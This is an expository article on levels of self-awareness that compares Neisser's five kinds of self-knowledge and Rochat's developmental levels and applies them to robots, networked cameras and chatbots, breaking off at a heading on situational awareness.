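# Levels of self-awareness applied to artificial agents

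## Self-awareness, self-models and what a level means

Self-awareness is awareness of one's own body, actions, past or standing with others, or of the kind of thing one is. Newborns, chimpanzees and adult humans do not all have the same kind of self-awareness, so psychologists have divided it into kinds and levels. Roboticists and AI researchers have since borrowed these schemes, or written their own, to describe the information machines have about themselves.

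Machines are harder to sort by level of self-awareness because their abilities come in odd combinations. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, fitted a model of a six-jointed robot arm to camera images, joint-angle readings and a few measurements of the position of the arm's end. The model then predicted that position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated nominal model. A chatbot, asked what it is, answers "I am an AI". Both machines seem to know something about themselves. The arm's model contains precise information about a body but none about what sort of thing has that body. The chatbot's answer correctly states what sort of thing it is, though so does a tape that plays "I am a recording". The central question about levels of self-awareness in machines is how far a robot with a learned model of its own body is from knowing that it is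 a trained artifact.

### Policies, training and self-models

Most of the machines discussed here run on a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does next based on what it senses and sometimes what it remembers. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent tries things, the results are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In training from data, the algorithm adjusts them until the network's output resembles recorded examples. A language model is a network trained from data to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further, partly by reward, before it serves as a chatbot, and one can then think of it as a policy whose actions are words.

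Neither kind of training requires a system to represent itself. A policy may steer a robot around a shelf simply because that reaction scored well. A self-model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict or control its own body, state or behaviour. The system must actually use the representation, so a blueprint of the robot stored in its memory is not a self-model if no process ever reads it.

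*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a robot that learns a model of its own body from the video of a single ordinary camera. The model predicts whether the body occupies a given point in space, and the robot uses it to plan movements and to detect and recover from damage. This is a sensorimotor self-model, meaning one learned from the relation between an agent's motor commands and the sensor readings that follow. In practice, researchers often use measured joint angles in place of the commands. Engineers can also write a robot's self-model by hand, which was the usual method for a long time.

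### Awareness without a claim about feeling

In philosophy, the word "self-awareness" implies consciousness, which makes it awkward to apply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) treats "self-aware" and "self-conscious" as equivalent, and self-consciousness as one form of consciousness. Philosophers dispute whether consciousness also requires self-awareness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents itself as being in that state, which would build some self-awareness into every conscious experience. The entry describes such theories as "far from being established".

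People who study machines mostly avoid the question of subjective experience. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, start from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of being in a state, and access consciousness, the availability of a state's content for reasoning, speech and action. They then define awareness in a way that requires less than either. On their definition, a system is aware to the extent that it can take in information, keep it and use it to pursue its goals. Even access consciousness presupposes a subject to whom the information is available, but their definition does not. Prescott (2021), in *Robot Self*, similarly separates the self as the subject of experience from the self as an object that one perceives, knows about and acts upon. Roboticists can work on the second without explaining the first.

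Levels of self-awareness in artificial agents are, in this sense, levels of knowledge and representation, and they don't indicate whether an agent feels anything. A robot "knows" where its arm is if it has that information and can use it to guide its actions.

The thinner notion of self-awareness keeps one part of the philosophers' notion, which is that a self-aware subject is aware of itself *as* itself, and not merely of something that happens to be itself. The philosopher John Perry, in a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he lacked first-person (*de se*) knowledge, which is knowing a fact about oneself as oneself. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that such cases reveal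 any special tie between "I" and action, but the first-person knowledge made a practical difference, since Perry stopped the chase only once he had it. Because this difference shows in behaviour, we can look for it in a machine.

### The knower and the known

William James made an earlier version of Prescott's distinction in *The Self*, a chapter of his 1892 *Psychology: Briefer Course*. He described the self as partly knower and partly known, and called the knower the "I" and the known the "Me". He insisted that these are two aspects of one self, not two things. The Me includes everything a person can call their own, including their body, clothes, family, reputation and bank account.

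A second distinction, easily confused with James's, is between implicit and explicit self-awareness. Implicit self-awareness shows only in perception and action, while explicit self-awareness involves thinking about oneself. The developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat builds on this contrast. His *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (2003) describes an experiment in which one-day-old infants turned their heads towards a touch on the cheek more often when it came from an experimenter's finger than when it came from their own hand. The newborns could tell their own touch from another's, but nothing suggests that they were thinking about themselves. Prescott calls this condition "a self that does not know it is a self".

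The best-known evidence for the explicit kind comes from the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised for chimpanzees in 1970. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on a part of the subject's body that it cannot see directly, such as the brow, and then gives it a mirror. The subject passes if it uses the reflection to find the mark and touch it on its own body. Researchers still dispute what a pass shows, but the definition behind the test is fairly clear. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, defines self-awareness in its most rudimentary form as "the ability to become the object of your own attention".

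By that definition the newborn has no self-awareness, and presumably neither does Chen and Tan's arm. Roboticists tend to start with a less demanding criterion. In *Toward Self-Aware Robots*, Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues (2018) decline to offer a strong definition and start from a robot's perception of itself as different from its environment and from other agents. Whether a given robot is self-aware therefore depends a good deal on the definition used, which is one reason for talking about levels.

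Engineers and psychologists use "explicit" differently. Chen and Tan call their self-model "explicit", and an engineer would agree, because it represents the robot's joint axes as numbers that anyone can read. A psychologist would call the arm's self-knowledge implicit, because the arm uses it to reach for things but cannot think about itself.

### Four senses of "level"

The word "level" suggests a ladder. Writers on self-awareness use it for at least four relations between one ability, A, and another, B:

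- A appears earlier than B as a child grows up.
- A is a prerequisite of B. This can be a strict claim, that nothing could possibly have B without A, or an empirical one, that creatures of a certain sort happen to need A in order to get B.
- B is more complex than A, in that it takes a richer representation or more machinery.
- A and B are simply different in kind, and the numbers are a filing system.

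Rochat, whose scheme has five levels above a zero point, uses more than one of these orderings. His levels follow the order in which they emerge between birth and the age of four or five, and he also ranks them by "relative complexity". He compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer, which suggests that later layers also depend on earlier ones. In human children the orderings may well coincide. Rochat does not treat higher levels as better for every purpose. He describes adults as moving up and down the scale all day, and notes that when tennis players start reflecting on the shape of their backhand, their game tends to collapse.

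If levels of self-awareness are ranked by when they appear in children, a machine can have a higher level without a lower one. Picking out one's own body in a camera image and giving one's own name are an example. Infants of three to five months detect the match between the limb movements they feel and the ones they see, according to studies cited in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), but they cannot yet say their names. By order of appearance, then, recognizing the body is the lower level and giving the name is the higher. But the first ability is not a strict prerequisite for the second, because a chatbot with no body or camera can give its name. Prescott observes the same reversal in social robots. Children develop knowledge of themselves alongside or ahead of their ability to communicate, whereas robots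 can talk nearly like adults with little such knowledge.

Ranking the two abilities by complexity reverses their order. A machine needs only one stored string of letters to give its name. To let a humanoid robot pick itself out beside a human, Chen and colleagues trained a pair of networks to match joint readings with body outlines, using 25,667 video frames. The networks chose the right body more than 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which can say its name, received the same scenes and joint angles without special training. It chose correctly 43 per cent of the time when the other body was human and 62 per cent when it was an identical robot, where chance is 50 per cent. Because the body was not GPT-5.5's own, this tested matching rather than self-recognition, but it does show that giving a name is the simpler ability for a machine. The two abilities also differ in kind, because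 a name and a body are different facts and neither can be worked out from the other.

Claims about prerequisites need the most care, because a dependence within one system can be mistaken for a general rule. The humanoid also had to learn a model of its body's shape in every pose. Chen and colleagues call the two problems logically coupled, because the robot seems to need some notion of its body to pick it out, but to learn about its body it has to know which one to watch. They had the robot learn to tell self from other first, as children do before they have a detailed picture of their own bodies. The body model then depended heavily on that first ability. When the researchers swapped the robot's outline with the other body's in half of the training images, the overlap between the predicted body and the true one fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

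A robot that learns a model of its body with others in view must first pick itself out. Other robots have learned such models with nobody else in view, so they never had to do this, though one could reply that the experimenters did it for them by clearing the room. The need to pick itself out first is empirical and applies to a particular way of learning.

Cases of brain injury are also evidence about whether one form of self-awareness depends on another. A patient known as K.C. lost his episodic memory, the memory of particular events in his own past, in an accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have remained self-conscious in other respects. This suggests that a person can keep other forms of self-awareness after losing episodic memory, but it doesn't show that a child could acquire them without it. A claim about levels may be about what a person needs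 to acquire a form of self-awareness or what they need to keep it.

### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries bins around a warehouse, where it is unit 14 among thirty identical machines. It has cameras, wheel sensors and one arm, but no language. Its developers trained its controller in a simulated warehouse, rewarding each delivered bin and penalizing each collision, and then copied the finished policy into the physical robot. The robot might know at least five things about itself.

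- Where it is. The robot keeps an estimate of its position on a map and corrects the estimate from what its cameras show. Most mobile robots need something like this to do their job.

- That this arm is its own. When two units work at the same shelf, the camera shows two arms that look exactly alike. Unit 14 knows which is its own if it can tell which one moves in step with its commands, and if it plans accordingly.

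- That it was here yesterday. Suppose its map records that a pallet blocked aisle six on Tuesday. That is information about the aisle. To know that it was there itself, the robot would have to hold the event as part of its own past, and the same map entry could just as well have come from unit 9.

- That people watch it. The robot slows down near people, but it would do that for any obstacle that cost it points in simulation. Knowing that people watch it means representing what they can see, for instance that a worker behind a shelf has no view of it.

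- That it was trained. Artifact knowledge, as we can call it, is first-person knowledge that one is a made system whose dispositions come from training. Unit 14 may take corners wide because the simulator punished scraped walls. Training then shapes every turn it makes, and still nothing inside it need represent that there was any training.

Perry's problem can arise anywhere on this list. Suppose the central computer tells every robot that unit 14 has a worn left wheel. Unit 14 could store the message and give unit 14 extra room in the aisles, as it would for any other machine, while driving just as hard on its own bad wheel, because it lacks the link from "unit 14" to itself. A file on its disk recording when and how its developers trained unit 14's controller would not supply that link either.

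## Neisser's five kinds of self-knowledge and Rochat's five levels

Unit 14 would need different information for each item on its list. It can find out which arm is its own by watching the camera image while it moves, but moving would not reveal that training had shaped it. Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, sorted human self-knowledge by the information that specifies the self in a 1988 paper, *Five Kinds of Self-Knowledge*. The information differed so much from one kind to another that he spoke of five selves. In 2003, Rochat proposed five levels to describe the order in which children come to know themselves.

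### Five selves and the information behind them

Neisser's ecological self is the self as one perceives it in relation to the physical surroundings, in a particular place and doing a particular thing. Neisser (1994), in *The ecological self in historical context*, traces the idea to the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who studied how the visual scene flows past a moving observer. As someone walks towards a wall, its surface appears to expand outwards from the point they are heading for. That expansion depends on the walker's position and movement as well as the wall's position, so a walker who perceives the wall also perceives themselves.

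Control of one's own movements is the other source of information. People feel an arm move, see it move and send the commands that move it, all exactly synchronized. Neisser concluded that whatever a person controls in this way belongs to the ecological self, even if it is not part of their biological body. In passages that Sandeep Gautam's blog *The Mouse Trap* (2009) quotes, Neisser points out that his jacket is part of this self only while he wears it, although he still owns it when it hangs in the closet. On this view, a practised wearer of an artificial limb who perceives the limb as part of themselves is correct.

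Neisser also drew on an experiment by Flavell, Shipstead and Croft (1980) about young children who cover their eyes and announce that nobody can see them. With their eyes covered, most two- and three-year-olds answered "no" to "Can I see you?". The same children agreed that the experimenter could see a nearby doll, their leg and even their head, so they knew the experimenter could still see. Neisser inferred that they took "you" to mean something close to the eyes, at the point they see from. The results were mixed when children covered only one eye, so this location is approximate at best.

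The interpersonal self is the self as perceived in live exchange with another person. An infant smiles, its mother smiles back, and the infant perceives itself as one side of that exchange. It does so through signals of emotional rapport, which Neisser took to be specific to each species. The ecological and interpersonal selves are both present from early infancy, and people perceive both directly, without reflection.

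The literary scholar Paul John Eakin emphasizes that the remaining three selves require reflection. The extended self is the self known through memory and anticipation, such as the person who went to the lake last summer and has a bath every evening. Eakin (1999), taking the ages from Neisser's paper, reports that children have an extended self by age three and know before age five that their mental life is private.

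The private self appears when children notice that other people do not share some of their experiences, for instance that nobody else can feel their toothache. It fits awkwardly into a scheme that sorts selves by information. Neisser was reluctant to call private experience information, because a pain does not specify anything beyond itself in the way that light specifies the layout of a room. Watanabe (2017), in *Phenomenological approach to the developmental study of the self*, quotes him on this and complains that developmental psychologists have completely neglected the private self. Watanabe's evidence is people's memories of suddenly realizing, as children, that they were themselves. One American schoolgirl remembered realizing this at about five and wondering for a week why she wasn't somebody else. The Dutch psychologist Dolph Kohnstamm collected such memories from newspaper and magazine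 readers and selected 95, in which the ages ranged from 3 to 14. Memories that volunteers report decades later are weak evidence of when these realizations happened.

The conceptual self is what a person believes themselves to be. Neisser believed he was an American, a husband and a professor, and also that he had a liver, which he had presumably never seen. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Ulric Neisser* (2009), he argues that every concept gets its meaning from a theory. To call something a dog is to assume that it has internal organs, that its parents were dogs and that it will die if it doesn't eat. A person's self-concept also depends on a theory, which they get mainly from what other people tell them. The theory guides what they notice about themselves, and it may be false. It can also change what they do. Neisser cites Carol Dweck's finding that children who consider themselves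 stupid, and think intelligence is fixed, learn less from school than children who think it can grow.

If a machine knows that it is a trained artifact, that knowledge belongs to Neisser's conceptual self, like a person's knowledge that they have a liver. The machine could learn it from what people say or write, but not just by looking around and moving.

Neisser's five selves are different kinds of self-knowledge, none higher than another, though Gautam reads them as stages of development. According to the obituary essay *Remembering Ulric Neisser*, the ecological and interpersonal selves appear together, and the conceptual self, though last on the list, develops alongside language, which puts its beginnings well before the age of five. The selves can also break down separately. Neisser counted phantom limbs among the disorders of the ecological self and paranoia among those of the conceptual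 self, while Alzheimer's disease starts in the extended self and only gradually affects the others. Healthy adults have all five selves at once and rarely notice that they are distinct.

### Six ways of looking in a mirror

Rochat does rank forms of self-awareness. Suppose a child takes the mark test with a yellow note on its forehead. Rochat distinguishes six ways the child might take what it sees:

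- Level 0, confusion. The child takes the reflection for more of the surrounding world. Birds that crash into mirrors are at this level, and so are dogs that threaten their own image, and adults for the instant in which their reflection startles them.
- Level 1, differentiation. The child registers that this image is unlike anything else in view, because it moves exactly as the child feels itself move. This match in time and form is called contingency.
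- Level 2, situation. The child explores the match, trying out movements and watching the result. It also treats the image as lying out there on a surface, at some place relative to its own body.
- Level 3, identification. The child recognizes the image as "me" and reaches for the note on its own forehead.
- Level 4, permanence. The child also recognizes itself in photographs and films from other times, when it was younger, somewhere else or in different clothes.
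- Level 5, self-consciousness. The child is aware of how it looks to other people, and can feel proud or ashamed of it.

Self-awareness is implicit up to Level 2 and explicit from Level 3. To find the note, the child has to treat the reflection as standing for the body it feels from within, including a forehead it has never seen directly. Rochat regards this as a symbolic achievement and places it around the middle of the second year, when children also start to distinguish themselves from others in speech.

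Rochat says that adults return to Level 0 in dreamless sleep and, more speculatively, when they are absorbed in a film. His levels are therefore both milestones in a child's development and states that an adult moves between during a day. Someone who fails a test for a level may have already reached that milestone but be in a lower state at the time.

### The first months

As evidence for Level 1 at birth, Rochat cites an experiment in which newborns rooted, or turned their heads towards a touch with their mouths open, more in response to a stranger's finger on the cheek than to their own hand. Babies can feel a difference because touching their own face produces a sensation in both the hand and the cheek, which nobody else's touch does. The experiment, reported in *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997), included only five newborns and eleven four-week-olds.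 The four-week-olds showed the opposite pattern. Rochat and Hespos interpret both results as signs that infants can tell the two touches apart. That is reasonable, since a difference in either direction requires some discrimination, but counting either direction as support also makes it easier to confirm the hypothesis by chance.

A later experiment gives somewhat better support. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that newborns watched a video of a paintbrush stroking another baby's face while the experimenter, Filippetti, stroked the newborns' own faces. They looked longer when the strokes coincided, but this preference disappeared when the video was upside down. Rochat (2019), in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, gives the babies' ages as 12 to 100 hours and concludes that newborns have a rudimentary map of their own bodies. Filippetti conceded that the tests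 do not prove that the infants identified themselves. Newborns also prefer upright faces in general, so they may have paid less attention to the inverted one.

Researchers once relied heavily on newborn imitation as evidence of early self-knowledge. A baby who pokes out its tongue after seeing an adult do it seems to be matching the adult's face to its own, which it has never seen. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1992 that six-week-olds even worked their tongues to the same side as the adult's, and Rochat used this as evidence for Level 2. The evidence has not held up well. In a 2016 study, Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly between the ages of one and nine weeks and found no sign that they copied any of the gestures. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that it did show imitation of tongue protrusion. By 2019 Rochat was calling newborn imitation controversial.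 Richmond (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, describes a rival account in which infants learn to mimic faces by associating what they do with what they see. On this account, they need feedback from something like a mirror because they cannot see their own faces.

A 1999 study by Rochat and Tricia Striano also supports level 2. They gave infants a pacifier that made a sound whenever they sucked hard enough. In one condition the pitch rose and fell with the pressure of the mouth, and in the other it varied at random. Two-month-olds sucked differently in the two conditions, but newborns did not. When the pitch followed the pressure, the two-month-olds more often pressed just hard enough to trigger the sound. Rochat interprets this as infants exploring the effects of their own actions.

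To investigate why this appears at two months, Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, simulated the experiment with two kinds of learning system. They ran 20 simulations per age group to match the original number of infants, and varied seven factors that might change with age, including muscle strength, fatigue, liking for novelty and the precision of hearing. In both kinds of system, the key factor was memory, meaning how many past sounds the simulated infant could take into account. A simulation can show only that a mechanism would be sufficient, not that real infants use it. Still, a baby may get from Level 1 to Level 2 by remembering more, without any new way of representing itself.

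Rochat thinks reaching is the least ambiguous sign of Level 2. By four months, infants systematically reach for things they see. Between four and six months, those who cannot yet sit steadily are less ready to reach for an object at a given distance than those who can. Infants with small weights on their wrists also reach less, although they can move the weighted arms without difficulty. Infants seem to take into account whether a reach would tip them over. This self-knowledge is much like what Neisser meant by the ecological self, and a robot's model of its own body might supply the same sort.

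Some other findings from this age are less secure. Earlier researchers reported that infants prefer a delayed video of their own kicking legs to a live one, and took this as evidence of a sense of agency. Zmyj, in *Infants’ preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, found no such preference in one group of six-month-olds. A second group preferred the delayed video both times it was tested, but individual infants' preferences were not consistent from one occasion to the other.

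### The mark test at eighteen months

By five or six months, infants look longer at a recording of another baby than at one of themselves, even when both babies wear the same clothes. Rochat does not count this as self-recognition, since a baby could be bored with a familiar face. The accepted sign of Level 3 is passing the mark test, which children begin to do at about 18 months.

Passing the mirror test seems to go along with other changes. Max Planck Society's *What counts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed 18-month-olds new objects and assigned some to the child and some to a doll. Children who recognized themselves in a mirror remembered their own objects better, while the other children remembered the doll's better.

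Failing the test is harder to interpret. Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, compared the classic procedure with an alternative and found that some 18-month-olds who can recognize themselves fail the classic one. A child may see the mark and recognize the face as their own, but feel no urge to touch it.

Culture also makes a large difference. Broesch and colleagues, including Rochat, reported in 2011 that hardly any of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months touched the mark. In a second experiment, most American and Canadian children touched it, but far fewer children from rural sites in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru did, even though they were three or four years old. The children probably differed in what they thought the situation called for, and the results don't show that a Kenyan five-year-old has no concept of herself.

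*Social awareness and early self-recognition* (2012) reports an experiment that supports this. The experimenters tested 86 children aged 14 to 52 months, marking only the child in some tests and also marking the parent and the experimenter in others. Similar proportions passed in both conditions. But when everyone in the room wore a mark, the children hesitated more to remove their own, and often touched it and left it there. They had recognized themselves but apparently wondered whether the mark was supposed to be there.

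### A sticker from three minutes ago

The main evidence for Level 4 comes from a delayed version of the mark test. Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996), in *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, filmed 42 children aged two to four playing a game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. Three minutes later, they showed the children the tape. None of the two-year-olds reached for the sticker, but a quarter of the three-year-olds and three quarters of the four-year-olds did. A second experiment, using instant photographs with 60 children, had similar results. Almost all the children who missed the sticker in the photographs could still say who was in the picture, and found the sticker once they had a mirror.

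One three-year-old in this line of research had a sticker on her forehead and watched herself on a television. She said it was Jennifer and there was a sticker, then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" Her position was like Perry's in the supermarket. She knew the girl's name and could see the sticker, but for the moment she did not connect "Jennifer" with "me".

In a direct comparison of 48 children aged two and a half to three and a half, 67 per cent reached for a sticker they saw in live video, and 37 per cent did so when the video was delayed. Rochat describes a sharper contrast, in which three-year-olds reach for the sticker when the video is live but not when it is a replay.

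More seriously, the difficulty may have nothing to do with the self. In *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation*, Suddendorf repeated the sticker test with 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds and added a second task. While the child looked away, an experimenter put a teddy bear in a box that the child could see only on the replay. If children fail the sticker test because they lack a self that extends through time, they should have less trouble finding the teddy. But 65 per cent of the children passed each task, and those who passed one tended to pass the other. Nearly all those who failed with the video succeeded when they had a mirror. Suddendorf concluded that young children find it hard to use a surprise in a recording to work out how things are now, whether the surprise concerns them or a toy.

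Suddendorf also notes that remembering the past would not help with the sticker. The experimenter places it without the child noticing, so the child has no experience of it to recall. A child might also pass without thinking about its past self, by seeing a sticker on the head in the picture and checking its own head. The test is therefore poor evidence about Neisser's extended self, which depends on memory.

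The words children use for themselves change at about the same age. According to Rochat, it takes until age four for most children who see themselves on television to say "me" instead of their own name. Suddendorf found this in 70 per cent of four-year-olds and 35 per cent of three-year-olds. However, children who used their own name were not significantly more likely to fail the sticker test, so the two signs of Level 4 may not measure the same thing.

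Rochat links Level 5 to the ability, at age four or five, to understand that someone else holds a false belief. But he also takes the embarrassment that children show in front of mirrors at two or three as a first sign that they have other people's view of them in mind. Level 5 would then begin before Level 4 is complete. He concedes that how this early embarrassment relates to the later ability is mostly a mystery.

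### Coarser divisions

Other writers distinguish fewer kinds of self. The developmental psychologist Michael Lewis separates the machinery of the self, which regulates the body without any thought about it, from the idea of "me", which develops in the second year. He and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn also described a categorical self, by which children place themselves in groups such as boys or girls. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher contrasts a minimal self, the subject of experience at this moment, with a narrative self, made up of the stories people tell about themselves. Gallagher's minimal self overlaps with Neisser's ecological self, and his narrative self includes much of Neisser's extended and conceptual selves.

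Legrain, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz (2011) gave children a separate recognition task for each of Rochat's three explicit levels, using a mirror, a photograph and a mask. Performance fell from one task to the next, which supports his ordering of those levels. Alain Morin's 2006 review compared nine models of consciousness and self-awareness. He considered two dimensions especially important, how far the self extends in time and how complex a person's representation of it is. Both vary by degree, which suggests that the number of levels in a scheme is partly a choice.

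### Where the two schemes meet

Neisser's five kinds do not correspond one to one to Rochat's five levels. The ecological self covers two of the levels. The interpersonal self has no level of its own. Rochat admits that his model leaves out the social side of self-awareness, although people are usually self-aware in the company of others.

The mismatch over the conceptual self matters most for machines. Rochat's levels don't include knowing what kind of thing one is. He notes that many psychologists treat passing the mark test as the sign of an emerging conceptual self, but a child can find a sticker on her forehead without any theory of what she is. She could even reach Level 5 without knowing that she has a liver or is a mammal. The omission is harmless in a scale of child development, because all the children are human and will learn this from other people.

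| Neisser's kind | Information that specifies it | Approximate age | Nearest of Rochat's levels | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Visual flow; the match between commands, felt movement and seen movement | From birth | 1 (differentiation) and 2 (situation) | Close match |
| Interpersonal | Emotional signals in live exchange | Early infancy | None | Smiling and turn-taking at two months count towards Level 2, but no level is defined by them |
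| Extended | Memory and anticipation | By 3 | 4 (permanence) | Level 4 requires recognizing one's past image, not remembering one's past |
| Private | Noticing that others do not share one's experiences | Before 5 | None | Level 5 appears at a similar age but concerns how others see one |
| Conceptual | Theories about oneself, mostly learned from other people | Alongside language | 3 (identification), in part | Level 3 requires recognizing one's body, not knowing what kind of thing one is |
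| No separate kind | How one appears to others | First signs at 2 to 3, clearer by 4 to 5 | 5 (self-consciousness) | Neisser divides this between the interpersonal and conceptual selves |

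## Scales of self-awareness written for machines

A scale of self-awareness for machines has to specify what information about itself a system must have, because machines, unlike children, cannot be assumed to learn from other people what kind of thing they are. Engineers first adapted Neisser's kinds of self-knowledge and Rochat's levels of self-awareness, and AI researchers have since written separate scales for language models.

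### What a smart camera can know

The computer scientist Peter Lewis and his co-workers turned Neisser's five kinds of self-knowledge into five levels of "computational self-awareness". Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, define them for a node, meaning one computer or device in a network. A hypothetical camera that tracks people through a building, together with other cameras, can illustrate the levels:

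- Stimulus-aware. The node has knowledge of what is reaching its sensors, but not of where a stimulus comes from or of anything past or future. The camera registers that somebody is in view and starts recording.
- Interaction-aware. The node knows that its own actions cause reactions in other nodes or in the environment. The camera learns that camera 6 usually picks up the people who leave its picture on the left, so camera 6 must be its neighbour.
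- Time-aware. The node has knowledge of what happened earlier or is likely to happen next. The camera keeps a record of traffic in the corridor and expects a crowd at noon.
- Goal-aware. The node has knowledge of its current goals, preferences and constraints, and can reason about them. The camera stores a formula that weighs accurate tracking against power use, and it behaves differently when the operator changes the weights.
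- Meta-self-aware. The node knows which of these levels it has and how elaborately it is running each one. The camera works out that forecasting traffic at night uses more power than it saves, and switches to a cheaper method until morning.

A node is not goal-aware if its goal exists only in its design. In the simplest cloud system that Chen and colleagues describe, the software follows if-then rules, such as adding computing capacity when the service slows down. The engineer who wrote that rule wanted a fast service, but the system does not represent that aim. If the owner decided that saving money mattered more than speed, the system would keep adding capacity until somebody rewrote the rule. A goal-aware system could store the aim as a function that scores possible outcomes, and work out a new response when the function changed.

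The same distinction applies to trained policies. The developers of unit 14, the warehouse robot, rewarded it for deliveries, but it is goal-aware only if it represents delivering bins as its goal.

Stimulus-awareness is a prerequisite for the other four levels, but designers can choose among those four without following a fixed order. A camera, for example, could have goals but no memory. The handbook contains eight designs that combine the levels in different ways, and it advises including only the capabilities that improve a system's results, because each one adds complexity.

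The first level is easy to reach. Chen and colleagues count knowledge of the outside world as "public" self-awareness because a node has that knowledge from its own point of view, so a motion-activated lamp probably qualifies, although it represents nothing about itself. The top level, meta-self-awareness, is narrower than Neisser's conceptual self, which is a person's theory of what they are. A meta-self-aware camera represents how its own monitoring works and what resources it uses, but it need not represent that it is a camera or that anybody built it.

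### A robot at Levels 0, 1 and 2

In *Artificial Self-Awareness for Robots*, AlQallaf (2023) applied Rochat's levels to Baxter, a robot with two arms and a camera. Level 0 is the working machine, including its sensors, a description of its joints and the software that plans its movements. Rochat (2003) called this level "confusion", but AlQallaf followed a later account in which newborns start with a basic unity of the senses. At Level 1 the robot must tell its own arms from the surroundings, and at Level 2 it must relate what it sees to what it feels over time. AlQallaf built and tested only Levels 1 and 2.

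*Enabling the Sense of Self in a Dual-Arm Robot* (AlQallaf and Aragon-Camarasa, 2020) describes an early version of Level 1. A Baxter robot waved its arms at random in four settings, some plain and some cluttered, while the researchers collected about 30,000 images, each paired with the joint readings from the same moment. They trained a neural network on three of the settings to label each pair "self" or "environment", and tested it on the fourth. The network was right 88.7 per cent of the time on average, with a low of 82.1 per cent in a cluttered laboratory.

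The researchers also mismatched images and joint readings to test whether the network used both. The correct label was "self" only if the arms were in the picture and the readings came from a moment when they were in view. If only one of these was true, the correct label was "environment". In cluttered settings, the network made most of its mistakes on pictures without the arms that were paired with readings from a moment when the arms were visible. It responded to bright objects, and in one setting it treated a yellow pot as part of the robot.

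A network could get all of these cases right by separately checking whether the picture contains arms like Baxter's and whether the joint positions would bring the arms into view. It would not have to check whether the posture of the arm in the picture matches the joint positions. The experiment therefore does not show that Baxter could pick out its own arm beside an identical one, as unit 14 would have to. The network also used single snapshots, so it could not use the timing of movements, which is part of the contingency behind Rochat's Level 1.

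AlQallaf's scale first takes time into account at Level 2. For the thesis, AlQallaf rebuilt Level 1 with a different network, which compressed the image and the joint readings into one code and averaged 80.3 per cent accuracy. For Level 2, a second network used the codes from two to ten consecutive moments to predict the next code, and a classifier labelled the prediction "self" or "environment". With two moments, accuracy in unfamiliar settings rose to 86.01 per cent. With ten, it was only 80.89 per cent, even though longer sequences generally made the predicted codes more accurate.

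AlQallaf interprets the improvement as greater "self-certainty", but Baxter was answering the same question more accurately. Rochat's infants, by contrast, do something new at Level 2, such as exploring the effects of their own movements or judging whether an object is within reach. The 2020 network, which had no information about time, also scored higher than the Level 2 system, though the two are too different to compare strictly. A short history seems to help a network label its robot's arms, but that is weak evidence that Baxter moved from one of Rochat's levels to the next.

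### A chatbot that meets its own output

Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) proposed a mirror test for programs that have no body. Their "textual mirror" has four stages:

1. The chatbot talks to a different program.
2. It talks to a second copy of itself.
3. Its own output comes back to it as though it were the other party's reply. This is the mirror.
4. The chatbot sends its output back to itself without any outside device, which the authors compare to inner speech.

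The chatbot has to work out for itself whom it is talking to. It could try to detect a copy by sending each message to itself first and comparing the two replies, but a perfect copy's replies would always match, so the chatbot could go on checking forever. Oktar and colleagues think it passes the mirror stage when it realizes that the two parties are one program in one place in memory. They rule out giving it a routine for looking up its partner's memory address, which they compare to implanting a self-recognition chip in a monkey's brain and then watching the monkey recognize itself.

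In an ordinary chat, the second and third stages would be easier to tell apart than this suggests, because a copy of the chatbot would answer a message, while a mirror would repeat it. A few lines of code could detect the repetition. But a person could also paste every message back, so a chatbot that notices the repetition has not necessarily recognized itself.

Oktar and colleagues also match their test to Rochat's levels, in what they call a preliminary sketch. At Level 0 the chatbot talks as if to somebody else. At Levels 1 and 2 it notices that there is copying and that the copying is continuous, and at Level 3 it realizes that it is talking to itself. Levels 0 to 3 follow Rochat fairly closely.

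At Level 4, the chatbot recognizes that it is a program in the memory of a computer. Rochat's Level 4 is permanence, the ability to recognize oneself in images from other times, and neither ability implies the other. A chatbot could recognize last week's transcript as its own without knowing that it is a program, or know that it is a program without recognizing the transcript. Knowing that one is a program is closer to Neisser's conceptual self. It is also part of artifact knowledge, but a chatbot could know it without knowing that training produced its dispositions. At Level 5, the chatbot understands that it is an agent in a digital world. This leaves out the awareness of other people's views that defines Rochat's Level 5. The authors wrote no code for the test, so it has no results.

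### Five levels of situational awareness

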